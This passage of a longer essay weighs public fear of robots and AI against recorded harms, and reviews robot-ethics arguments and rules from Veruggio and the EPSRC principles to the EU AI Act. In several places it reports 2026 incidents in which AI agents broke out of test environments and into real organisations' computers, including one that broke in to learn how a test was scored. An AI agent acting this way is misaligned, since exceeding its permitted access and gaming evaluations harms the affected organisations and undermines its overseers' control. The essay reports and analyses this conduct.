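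The misbehavior of software agents bears on robot safety in two indirect ways. Engineers increasingly control robots with the same kind of AI model they use in software agents, and a robot that carried out its instructions in an unintended way could hit someone. An agent could also break into a system that controls machines, such as those in a warehouse or a fleet of cars. Both are reasons for concern, but a physical robot is slower than software, can be in only one place, and often has an emergency stop that works regardless of what the robot's software does. The rate at which agents misbehave in a cyber test is therefore not a good estimate of the rate at which robots will hurt people.

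It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude, from seeing a humanoid robot fall over, that AI is nowhere near dangerous. A robot's clumsiness is a poor measure of AI's other abilities, just as picking up the pieces is a poor measure of how well a program plays chess.

### How expert opinion has changed

In 2015 many experts thought that people worried too much. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, collected statements from five of them, and they have held up unevenly:

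- David Autor, an economist, said that commentators exaggerated how far machines would replace workers. The employment figures still mostly support him, although he also thought that machines faced immense challenges in tasks requiring creativity and common sense, and these challenges have become much smaller.
- Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research did not think people would lose control of intelligent machines, because they would be "very proactive" about how they used them. The 2026 incidents are awkward for this prediction, since they involved developers who were trying to be careful.
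- Jeff Hawkins, who founded an AI company, said there was "no existential threat" and that people could easily change direction if one appeared. He was talking about machines modelled on part of the brain, which are not the ones that companies ended up building.
- Michael Littman, a computer scientist, called it unrealistic to fear that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on us. He was probably right, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to wake up. Littman also took nearer dangers seriously, such as automated systems crashing the economy or shutting down the power supply.
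- Deborah Johnson, an ethicist, pointed out that humans decide what to delegate to a machine and whether it is reliable enough. This is still true, and it tells us whom to blame when they decide badly, but it doesn't make bad decisions less likely.

By 2026, some of the strongest warnings came from people who run AI companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for coordination on how fast the technology advances. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he agreed. Both men have commercial motives that could lead them to overstate or understate the danger, so their agreement should be treated as weaker evidence than the METR investigation.

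Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Researchers disagreed widely, and their answers changed with the wording of the question, so the 5% is not a reliable estimate of the risk. The survey does show that many specialists took the danger seriously before the recent incidents.

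Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, is among those who still think the danger is overstated. He argues that the large language models behind today's agents are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, some of the worst scenarios are further away than Amodei thinks. But an agent doesn't need human-level intelligence to break into a company's computers, so his argument answers fears of a takeover better than fears of the kind of harm that has already occurred.

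The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also suggests a slower pace. Among experts who assumed that AI able to outperform most professionals would arrive this century, the median date was 2050, though the institute has noted elsewhere that experts seem to be underestimating recent progress. Knowing when machines will become very capable wouldn't be enough to predict whether people will keep control of them.

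### Comparing the harm with the fear

The surveys and the records of harm measure different things, so the comparison can only be rough:

| Possible harm | What has happened | How many people fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury from a workplace robot | 41 known US deaths in 26 years | 61 mentions of safety, including hacking and privacy, among 391 employees who had used robots |
| Being hurt by a driverless car | About 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, for Waymo on city streets | 30% of Americans in a 2017 poll expected driverless cars to cause more deaths |
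| Losing work to AI | A 19% employment gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs, but no widespread displacement | 49.2% of Americans in 2025 feared AI replacing people in the workforce |
| AI agents escaping control | Several break-ins at real organisations in 2026 | No direct figure, but 63% of Americans in 2023 supported a ban on AI smarter than humans |

Fear exceeds the recorded harm most in the case of driverless cars, at least for Waymo on city streets. In 2017, the people who expected more deaths had little evidence either way, so their expectation may have been reasonable then, but it would be harder to defend now. The general fear that factory robots will kill people also exceeds the recorded harm, although a maintenance worker who has to enter a robot's cage faces a danger that most people never do.

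The evidence so far doesn't show that AI has replaced a large part of the workforce. But many people who fear losing their jobs to AI are presumably thinking about the next ten years, and today's employment figures can't show that they are wrong. For young workers in occupations exposed to AI, decent evidence already supports the fear.

People may fear software agents too little, or fear the wrong thing about them. Pollsters seldom ask whether an agent might ignore the limits of its task, and someone who pictures a robot uprising may not recognise the danger in a program that breaks into a company's computers to find out how a test is scored. The most common AI fear in Chapman's 2026 survey, harm to the political process, is even harder to compare with actual harm, because nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without AI.

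Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a rare one won't happen. If AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 years without one, so two decades without a catastrophe would not rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same every year. Those years could understate the future risk if developers make agents more capable and give them more access, while the incidents of 2026 could overstate it if developers get better at controlling agents.

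## Why some argue that robot ethics is urgent

Robot ethics could be urgent even if people's fear of robots comes entirely from films. If a care home wants to buy a robot that lifts residents out of bed, someone has to decide whether the home may use it, whether residents can refuse, and who pays if it drops one of them. These decisions depend on what the robot does and how many homes buy one, not on whether or why people fear robots.

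### The comparison with computers

One version of this argument compares robots with computers. Lin, Abney and Bekey (2011), in *Robot ethics*, reason roughly like this:

1. Computers brought social harms, such as losses of privacy, that people dealt with only after the harms had become widespread.
2. Robots are likely to do the same.
3. Dealing with such harms early costs less than dealing with them late.
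4. So people should work on the ethics of robots now.

The argument made by philosophers Patrick Lin and Keith Abney and roboticist George Bekey doesn't mention fear or an uprising. *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press* (Lin, 2011) reprints the preface to a book they edited on the subject. In it, they grant that popular culture has made people "perhaps hypersensitive" to the challenges robots may create, but they still call for discussing those challenges. So they accept a psychological explanation for some of the worry, but don't think it makes the discussion unnecessary.

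The second step is an imperfect analogy between robots and computers. Robots may spread more slowly than computers did, because somebody has to build, install and maintain each one. But their mistakes can be harder to put right. In The Next Web's interview *Ethical Robotics and Why We Really Fear Bad Robots* (2010), Lin points out that nobody can undo a physical injury the way a bank can restore an account it erased by accident.

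Lin supports the third step with examples of delay. The Human Genome Project began in 1990, but Americans waited nearly two decades for a law to stop employers and insurers from using genetic profiles against them. Companies sold sunscreen containing nanoparticles when few studies had examined whether the body absorbs them. These examples show that policy came late, but not how much an earlier start would have helped. Lin also mentions deaths caused by cyberbullying, but a committee on computer ethics in 1980 might not have foreseen it, let alone prevented it.

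In the same interview, Lin argues that robot ethics is urgent because of what robots were already doing or soon would do. He puts military robots first, because armies relax rules that apply to civilians and because a military robot's job may be to kill. He also asks whether people should leave children and the elderly with robots, and who is liable when a surgical robot injures a patient. He considers the "Terminator" scenario so distant, if it is possible at all, that it is hard to justify much effort on it "at present".

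Some of Lin's expectations are now out of date. He thought self-driving cars might never arrive, because people might not find them reliable enough to trust. Cal Poly's *Current and Recent Funded Projects*, a list of his group's work, includes several articles about them from 2016 and 2017, and Waymo's cars have since driven hundreds of millions of miles without a driver. Loss of control has also become much more prominent. Heads of AI companies now warn about it, and in 2026 AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations. The comparison with computers still holds because it never depended on a takeover, but anyone who makes it today has more harms to consider.

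### Policy vacuums

In the interview, Lin borrows the philosopher James Moor's term "policy vacuum" for the gap between a technology and the rules for it. Moor (1985), in *What Is Computer Ethics?*, writes that a policy vacuum arises when computers let people do something new and the rules for doing it are missing or inadequate. A burglar who steals an office computer doesn't create a policy vacuum, because everyone already knows that burglary is wrong.

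People often also lack the concepts they would need to write a rule. Moor's example is the 1984 American presidential election, when television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. People had been asking how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election, but now they had to ask what a fair election is. Moor expects questions like this last one once a technology is part of an institution and no longer just a tool for doing an old job.

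Care robots could raise the same kind of question. If a council promises every housebound resident a daily visit, and a robot calls on an old man each morning, does that count as a visit? Engineers can measure how safely the robot helps him out of his chair, but the council can't use that measurement to determine whether it has kept its promise.

Moor thinks computers will create many such vacuums because they are "logically malleable": people can shape them to do any activity that can be described as inputs, outputs and logical steps. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is much less malleable, but robots may be becoming more so. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, describes systems in which the same AI model can control different machines and do different tasks, but adds that most are still at the research, pilot or early commercial stage.

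Liu mainly worries that governments will take too long to notice and respond to what robots do. In a warehouse, for example, mobile robots may take over carrying goods while workers keep picking and packing them. The workers still have jobs, so employment figures don't change, even if the work has become faster or the hours shorter. Liu doesn't deny that there are rules, such as the European Union's laws on AI and machinery and engineers' detailed safety standards for robots, but sees a lack of regular reporting on where companies use robots and how this affects people's work.

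This claim is narrower than Moor's and easier to act on. But Liu exaggerates in calling the delay the "biggest risk". Liu also describes it as a "risk multiplier", which makes other harms worse, and a delay in noticing a small harm can't matter much.

### Collingridge's dilemma

A government that wants to act early has to know what to do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. He adds that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

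A technology becomes difficult to control partly because people reorganise their lives around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that the technology also creates groups with an interest in keeping it. A care home that buys lifting robots may lay off the staff who did the lifting and build narrower rooms. If the robots then turn out to injure people with brittle bones, the home can't easily stop using them, and the manufacturer will probably lobby against a ban.

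Advocates of early action often cite Collingridge's dilemma, but half of it is a reason to wait, because early rules may be aimed at the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) notes that some early attempts to regulate activity on computer networks went too far. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes early debate about what a driverless car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Waymo's actual difficulties, however, have included handling stopped school buses and closed freeway lanes.

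Even a correct answer to that early question might not have been much use. Tasioulas (2019), in *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, cites surveys in which most people said that a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of bystanders, but that they would rather ride in one that always saves its passenger. Cars designed to make that sacrifice might therefore attract hardly any buyers.

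Collingridge thought some control was still possible. As Genus and Stirling explain, he wanted decisions to be "corrigible", meaning that people can still reverse them cheaply after discovering a mistake. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferred many small units to a few very large ones. The care home could follow this advice without predicting what will go wrong, by trying the robots on one floor and keeping its hoists and some trained staff.

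This is less helpful when harm spreads faster than people can react. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in such cases an early intervention based on limited information may prevent harm that a later, better informed one cannot. If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to every lifting robot in the country on the same night, a careful trial on one floor of one home won't protect the residents. To prevent this, someone would need to have already required manufacturers to release updates gradually.

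### Machines that need some ethics of their own

Rules for people may not be enough if machines make decisions that nobody checks. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argue that engineers should therefore start building some moral competence into machines. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), make a similar case. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

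1. Machines increasingly act without a person approving each choice.
2. Designers can't foresee every situation that a machine will meet.
3. Some of its choices can harm or wrong people.
4. So the machine needs some ability to respond to morally relevant facts.

A robot doesn't need a conscience to make limited ethical decisions. The Andersons, for example, programmed a small robot to remind patients to take their medicine. If a patient refuses, the robot has to choose between accepting the refusal, reminding her again and telling a doctor. It weighs the harm of missing the dose, the good the medicine would do, and the patient's right to decide for herself. It might only remind her again if she refuses a painkiller, but call the doctor if she refuses a heart drug.

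Many robots don't need to reason about ethics. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) distinguishes "explicit" ethical agents, which reason with ethical principles, from "implicit" ones, whose designers have built in constraints that keep them safe. An autopilot is an implicit ethical agent, and so is a warehouse arm with a sensor that stops it when someone comes near. The workers whom robots have killed during maintenance mostly needed a machine that stayed off, not one that could reason about ethics. So the argument applies best to robots that deal with people in unpredictable settings, such as homes and hospitals.

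Even there, someone could accept the first three steps and conclude that people should not hand such choices to machines. In the 2010 interview, Lin says that even if a babysitting robot were perfectly ethical, it would still be an open question whether parents ought to use it, since they may owe their children their own love and attention. Allen and Wallach acknowledge the objection in the title of their chapter in Lin's book, where they ask whether moral machines are a contradiction in terms or an "Abdication of Human Responsibility".

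Others doubt that engineers can build robots that make sound moral decisions. Tasioulas reports two reasons for this doubt. There may be no algorithm sensitive enough for the endless variety of moral situations, and good moral judgement may require emotions such as guilt and empathy. He also thinks engineers can start without settling moral philosophy, because people with different moral theories agree on many basic standards.

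A modest form of the argument seems right. If a company is going to sell a medicine robot anyway, it should make sure the robot handles a refusal well, and this takes time to get right. AI companies already train chatbots to decline some harmful requests, which is a rough kind of machine ethics. But even if a machine is made more morally competent, people still have to decide which choices it should have.

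### How likely a harm has to be

A person can think early work on a harm is worthwhile while being almost sure that the harm won't happen. Let *H* be the size of the harm, *p* its probability, *r* the share of it that early work would prevent, and *c* the cost of the work. On average the work prevents *p* × *r* × *H*, so it is worth doing when

*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Suppose that a faulty type of care robot could do £1,000 million of harm (*H*), that early research would prevent 10% of this (*r*), and that the research costs £1 million (*c*). The research is then worth its cost if the probability that the robots are faulty (*p*) is more than 1%. Someone who is 98% sure that the robots are fine should still pay for it, even if she isn't afraid of them, because the expected saving is 0.02 × 0.1 × £1,000 million, or £2 million, which is twice the cost.

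This shows that the research is worth doing, but not that it is urgent. It might be better to wait until we know whether the danger is real, and spend the money only if it is. Suppose *p* is 5% and waiting would settle the matter. The value of waiting then depends on how much of the harm later work could still prevent:

| When the work happens | Share of the harm it would prevent | Average gain, minus cost (£ million) |
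|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 4 |
| Later, if change has become difficult | 4% | about 2 |
| Later, if change is still fairly easy | 9% | about 4.5 |

In the first row, the research costs £1 million and prevents £5 million of harm on average. In the other two rows, there is only a 5% chance that anyone has to pay for it. Acting now is better if robots become hard to change, while waiting is better if they stay easy to change. This example puts numbers on Collingridge's dilemma and shows why he cared so much about corrigibility, since people have less need to hurry if they can correct their mistakes cheaply later.

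### Where the calculation goes wrong

The main difficulty in practice is estimating *r*, the share of the harm that early robot ethics prevents. Nobody has measured it, and it could easily be much less than 10%. If it is 1%, the probability of harm has to exceed 10% before the research is worth its cost. If it is 0.1%, the research isn't worth its cost even if the harm is certain. Early work can also make things worse. For example, a badly written rule might protect residents from an imaginary danger and give the home an excuse to ignore a real one.

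The cost of early work depends on the kind of work. A study of care robots is cheap, but a ban could leave nurses with injured backs and residents waiting for help. If a ban costs £100 million and prevents 10% of the harm, it isn't worthwhile even if the harm is certain. The same estimate of danger can therefore justify studying a robot but not banning it. Woods's complaint about people who keep safer cars off the road applies to expensive precautions, and it barely weakens the case for research.

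The formula also gives strange results when *H* is enormous. If a robot takeover would do a trillion units of harm, with *r* at 10% and *c* at 1, a probability of more than 1 in 100 billion is enough to justify the work. Nobody can tell whether the true probability is above or below that. By assuming even greater harm, we could justify spending almost any amount to prevent almost any imagined disaster. We could also justify the opposite policy, since we can always imagine a tiny chance that robot ethics will delay an invention that would have saved humanity.

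One sensible response is to use the formula only where there is some evidence for *p*, such as injury records, test results or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. This doesn't exclude all extreme risks. The AI agents' break-ins are evidence about how well people control such systems, although they are not nearly enough to estimate the probability of a takeover.

Lin's view fits this fairly well. He says that planning for a scenario can be useful however remote it is, and gives counterterrorism as an example, but he also says that a robot takeover doesn't deserve much effort. The two remarks are compatible if the planning takes little effort, such as a few people spending a week thinking through an unlikely disaster.

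### Jonas and Sunstein on precaution

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that modern technology could do irreversible damage to people who aren't yet born and can't object. He proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine what could go wrong, because they see how much something matters when they think about losing it. When the stakes are high enough, he thought, people should also give more weight to pessimistic predictions than to optimistic ones.

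The fear Jonas had in mind is one that people deliberately cultivate on behalf of others, rather than panic. It helps them discover what to protect. Like the emotions Roeser describes, this fear can draw attention to a neglected harm, but it isn't evidence that the harm is likely.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects to precaution as a general rule. He argues that every option carries risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid every option, including doing nothing. Woods's point about driverless cars is an example, since keeping them off the road leaves people exposed to the risks of human drivers. Sunstein thinks the rule seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

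This is a strong objection to applying Jonas's rule to ordinary robots. A care home that gives priority to the worst prediction about a lifting robot should, to be consistent, do the same for tired nurses, so the rule gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

Jonas, however, was mainly concerned with gambles that put the future of humanity at stake, and on these he and Sunstein disagree less than it seems. Sunstein accepts special precautions against catastrophes, even when their probability is unknown, as long as people also consider the downsides of those precautions. So the two could probably agree to treat a robot vacuum cleaner differently from an AI agent with access to a power grid. They would still need to decide which predictions of catastrophe to take seriously, on some basis other than how vividly people can imagine them.

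### Hype and distraction

Some people worry that calling robot ethics urgent feeds hype. A company may welcome the claim that its robots raise profound questions, since this makes them sound more capable than they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI and robotics notes that press coverage helps the field but may also undermine it.

The word "urgent" causes some of the hype about robots because it can suggest that a disaster is close. It can also mean that somebody will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. If a hospital is signing a ten-year contract for surgical robots this month, the question of who is liable for their errors is urgent, even if the robots are mediocre. Researchers who say which decision they mean and when it is due are much less likely to add to the hype.

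A related objection is that worrying about future machines draws attention from people whom machines are harming now. Tasioulas calls this "a persistent danger". He describes a program that some American courts used to predict who would reoffend. It was twice as likely to wrongly label black offenders high-risk as it was white offenders.

Gilardi's experiments suggest that apocalyptic warnings don't make the public forget about present harms. The warnings could still draw research funding away from those harms, because a foundation can't spend the same money on both. A better reply is that some work helps with both present harms and the catastrophes people warn about. Tasioulas thinks it is hard to justify using robots and AI systems unless people can trace what caused them to behave as they did. Good records of those causes would help a defendant challenge a biased prediction today, and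 would help investigators work out why an agent had left its test.

Many of the urgent questions are about the present, although the objection also assumes they are mostly about the future. Tasioulas sorts the ethical questions about robots and AI under five headings: functionality, inherent significance, rights and responsibilities, side-effects, and threats. "Inherent significance" means that it can matter whether a human or a machine does something, even if the machine does it just as well. For example, software may have rejected every application from someone who has been out of work for a year, without a person reading any of them. He has a complaint even if the software is as fair and accurate as a human recruiter, and nobody has to estimate the probability of the harm because it has already happened.

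Tasioulas wants people to base robot ethics on a realistic view of what robots can do now and in the foreseeable future. This is good advice, but people have to reapply it whenever the machines change. In 2019 he placed artificial general intelligence "at best in the very remote future", a common view then but much harder to defend now. An ethics committee following his advice would have had little reason in 2019 to discuss software that breaks out of its own tests, but it should probably discuss such software soon.

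## How public fear has shaped rules for robots

Roboticists have written ethical rules for their field partly because they worried that the public would reject robots, as people in Britain and elsewhere in Europe had rejected genetically modified (GM) food. A rule written for this reason may protect people from robots, or it may only reassure them. One way to tell which is to ask what the rule would achieve if nobody were afraid.

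### Veruggio's roboethics

The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002. *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2010) describes how roboticists and humanities scholars met in Sanremo in 2004 to found the new field. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, then funded a "roadmap" of ethical problems, to which more than 50 people contributed.

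Veruggio writes in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap* that nuclear physicists, bioengineers and computer scientists faced the ethics of their work only after shocking events or public concern forced them to. In many countries, the public wanted to stop the research or control it strictly. Veruggio expected robotics to come under the same scrutiny within a few years, so he wanted roboticists to start thinking about ethics before something terrible happened.

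This argument combines two reasons for acting early: to prevent a terrible event that would hurt people, and to prevent a public backlash that would hurt a field of research. Either can happen without the other. Veruggio's choice of topics suggests that he cared about more than the backlash, since most of them would do little to calm people who fear killer robots. He looked only about ten years ahead and left aside whether robots might become conscious or deserve rights. He concentrated on the people who design, make and use robots, and asked who is responsible when a robot causes harm, what happens to private information, and whether poor countries will be left behind.

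Veruggio presented the roadmap as a list of open problems, not a declaration of principles. It therefore did not make robots safer by itself, but it did help set an agenda. *The Quest for Roboethics* (Capurro, 2011) describes two projects that the European Union funded in the following years, one of which set out to rank the foreseeable ethical risks of new information technologies.

### The British principles of robotics

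In September 2010 two British research councils invited engineers, lawyers, artists and social scientists to a retreat about robots. One was the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of the country's robotics. The group wrote five principles, which the EPSRC published online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, reprint with a commentary. In short, they are:

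1. Nobody should design robots mainly as weapons, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Designers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

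The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who helped write the principles, says in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that officials held the retreat because they worried the British public might reject robots as it had rejected GM food. They told participants that such a rejection would severely threaten the economy. The government was also concerned about particular people promoting fear of robots in the media, and wanted to draw attention to how safe robots were.

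The academics wrote the principles without being asked to by the officials, because they wanted something to show for their time. The academics, not the officials, insisted that robots are not responsible under the law and that nobody should deceive users about what robots can do. Bryson recalls that they were strikingly united in thinking the greatest moral hazard was that people find robots too charming. Someone who thinks of a robot as a person may blame it for an accident, and the company that built it badly may escape blame.

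Most of the principles would be needed even if nobody feared robots, and some would be needed more. Boden and colleagues give the example of a toy robot whose owner has become attached to it. The manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge the family for meeting them. A customer who feared robots would be harder to exploit this way. The fifth principle helps anyone who finds a stranger's robot embedded in their house and wants compensation, whether or not they fear robots.

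Fear of a backlash is much more visible in seven "messages" the group published alongside the principles. The messages say that bad practice hurts the whole field, and they commit roboticists to contacting journalists who print erroneous stories. The commentary warns that roboticists could end up like GM scientists, whose press statements, it claims, no longer have any effect. Correcting a false story is worth doing, but these messages are at least partly about the reputation of robotics.

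The first principle is the hardest to classify. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who also helped write the principles, published the draft on his blog, and readers immediately objected to the exception for national security. Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, replied that the exception was the part he was least happy with. Armies were already using armed robots, and the group hoped that military roboticists would accept the other principles if the first did not condemn their work. He also thought that ruling out lethal robots in civilian life was essential for public trust.

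The resulting principle allows killer robots where people were already building them and forbids them only where hardly anyone was, so it reassures the public more than it protects them. It still has some value, since police forces might want such machines. But it would not have forbidden Dallas police from killing a gunman in 2016 with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot, because the robot's makers had not designed it mainly to kill.

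Winfield later told the British Parliament that it was "vital" to address public fears. His written evidence, *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, calls many of these fears misplaced but says that some, such as worries about jobs and privacy, are genuine. People trust airliners, he argues, because regulators certify them strictly and investigate crashes thoroughly. If governments did the same for driverless cars, they could make the cars safer and so reduce public fear.

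Principles alone don't build public trust in robots. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, found ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them from 2017, but little evidence that organisations were putting such principles into practice. They recommend being sceptical of any organisation that claims to be ethical but doesn't, for instance, publish who sits on its ethics board.

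Discussing robot ethics in public can increase fear of robots. Prospect's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* reports that Winfield told a journalist that scientists who discuss ethics are just behaving responsibly. After the news story about robot ethics appeared, he spent several days on national radio explaining that scientists do not expect killer robots to revolt.

### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

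In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, presented a draft report on robots and the law. It begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, a clay creature of Jewish legend. The resolution that the Parliament adopted in February 2017 kept both references but toned down some of the draft's warnings. The table compares the two versions of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the draft (2016) and the resolution (2017).

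| Subject | Draft | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades. Could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and its survival, if people don't prepare | Possible in the long term |
| Jobs | Robots may take over a large part of human work | Robots might not automatically replace workers, though lower-skilled jobs are more vulnerable |
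| Responsibility for harm | Calls for new rules on how to hold a machine responsible | Asks whether the existing rules are sufficient |

Members removed the draft's alarming prediction about losing control, but they still called it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". However, they voted down the draft's request that governments seriously consider a general basic income, despite the widespread fear of job loss.

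Most of the other requests concern practical problems. Members wanted a register for certain kinds of advanced robot, a "black box" in each advanced robot to record its decisions, a code of conduct for engineers, and possibly a European agency for robotics and AI. They also wanted special attention for children, elderly people and people with disabilities who might become emotionally attached to robots. The FIAMC's *Robots*, a summary of the committee's version, mentions emergency off switches for robots, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for accidents involving driverless cars.

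Newspapers were more interested in the resolution's idea of eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. This was one of several ways of compensating victims that the resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study. The Independent, for example, published *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘*. A contributor to Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017) complained that such headlines had distracted readers from the code of conduct.

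The proposal has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons even though nobody thinks they have feelings. Delvaux argued in her draft that if a robot learns from experience and then does something unforeseeable, the victim may be unable to show that any particular human was at fault. An electronic person with its own money could then compensate the victim.

But it could also protect companies at the expense of victims. Suppose a company sets up its delivery robot as an electronic person with £10,000, and the robot does £1 million of damage. If the victim can sue only the robot, she loses £990,000 and the company loses very little. Bryson and two legal scholars raised this kind of objection in 2017, and Gènéthique's *European Parliament* (2017) complained that the committee was taking responsibility away from human beings. Compulsory insurance would pay victims without this disadvantage.

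In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood. They thought the proposal was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and a view of robots distorted by science fiction. If they were right, fiction had led politicians to exaggerate how independent robots are, and so to propose a rule that might have made people less safe. Delvaux could still have been right about the gap in the law, because a robot can be unpredictable without resembling the robots in science fiction.

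The vote was 451 to 138, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, but the Parliament cannot propose laws. Delano (2017) reported that sources in Brussels found the draft far-fetched and that the Commission did not seem eager to act on it. By 2020 the Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept several of the more practical ideas in a different form. It requires human oversight and automatic records for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, and developers must register many of these systems in a public database. It also gives people a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, and it bans companies from using AI to exploit a person's age or disability in ways likely to cause serious harm. A separate 2024 law on defective products now covers software and makes it easier for people harmed by complex products to prove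 their case. In 2025, the Commission dropped a proposal on liability for AI.

These laws regulate particular uses and products instead of giving robots a status of their own. The worry about control returned in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its preamble lists problems of control among those risks. Unlike a remark about the survival of the species, this requirement obliges developers to act, and officials can at least check whether they have done the assessment.

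### Autonomous weapons and the public conscience

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Martens Clause, named after the Russian diplomat who proposed it at a peace conference in 1899, gives campaigners for a ban on such weapons an unusual legal reason to care what the public thinks. In cases that no treaty addresses, the modern version of the clause puts civilians and soldiers under the protection of established custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience".

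Lawyers disagree about how much the Martens Clause adds to treaty law. Some read it as a reminder that a weapon isn't legal just because no treaty mentions it. Others think a weapon could be illegal because it offends the public conscience. On the second reading, widespread opposition to a weapon would carry legal weight, though there is no settled way to measure that opposition.

The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013. She found that 55% of respondents opposed them and 39% strongly opposed them, while about a quarter were in favour. Michael Horowitz, also a political scientist, objected that people had answered without any context. In experiments he published in 2016, Americans became more supportive of developing such weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if this would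 protect American troops. He concluded that researchers should be modest in their claims about public opinion on a weapon few people know much about.

Both sets of results can be right, since Carpenter measured people's first reaction and Horowitz measured what could change it. Carpenter and Horowitz disagree about whether the first reaction tells us much about the public conscience. Horowitz seems right that this reaction is a poor guide to what voters would accept in a war. But the philosopher Peter Asaro has pointed out that conscience isn't the same as preference. A mother might support torturing a prisoner if she heard it would save her son's platoon, and still think torture is wrong. To measure conscience, pollsters would have to ask people what they think is right after they have heard the arguments on both sides.

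They would also have to separate conscience from fear. Someone may think it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier. Comparing error rates, as Woods does, would not answer that objection. Someone who only fears that the weapon will hit the wrong building should change her mind if it proves more accurate. Horowitz's experiments also show that fear doesn't always lead people to support a ban, because those who are afraid of an enemy's robots may want some of their own.

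Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement, and Russia has long resisted a binding treaty. The group has until the end of 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement, and a review conference is due to consider its work in November. Public opposition has kept the subject on the agenda, but as of autumn 2026 no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons.

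### Political responses to the 2026 incidents

After AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations in 2026, politicians and companies responded in several ways. Some of the responses deal with the danger more directly than others:

- OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, as the Associated Press reported in September, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. An agent can't escape from a training run that isn't happening, so this reduced the danger while it lasted.
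- Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. This could reveal what went wrong, but it doesn't correct anything by itself.
- The United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. It would be useful if an agent from one country attacked computers in the other and somebody had to explain quickly that it was an accident.
- President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

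The accord could reassure people without protecting them. Whether it protects them depends on what the auditors may inspect and what happens if they find that a company's agents can leave their test environments. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", but he also promised never to "stifle" AI. California's freeway ban on Waymo, by contrast, kept the cars away from the places where they had driven dangerously.

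The evidence that public fear caused all this activity is weak. Pew and Chapman University both finished their 2026 interviews before the July attack, so their figures can't show that the attack frightened anyone. Politicians may have been reacting to the incidents themselves, or to warnings from people who run AI companies. Axios reports that a federal investigation of AI companies, which officials confirmed in September, had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. In late July, a week after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, an EU law took effect that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

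### Evidence, accommodation and political force

Policymakers can use public fear in at least three ways, and they need different facts for each. Suppose a city council learns that 60% of residents fear delivery robots on the pavement.

The council might treat the fear as evidence of danger. Reports from blind residents that the robots keep bumping into them would be such evidence. But if most of the 60% who are afraid have never encountered one of the robots, counting collisions would be a better way to assess the danger.

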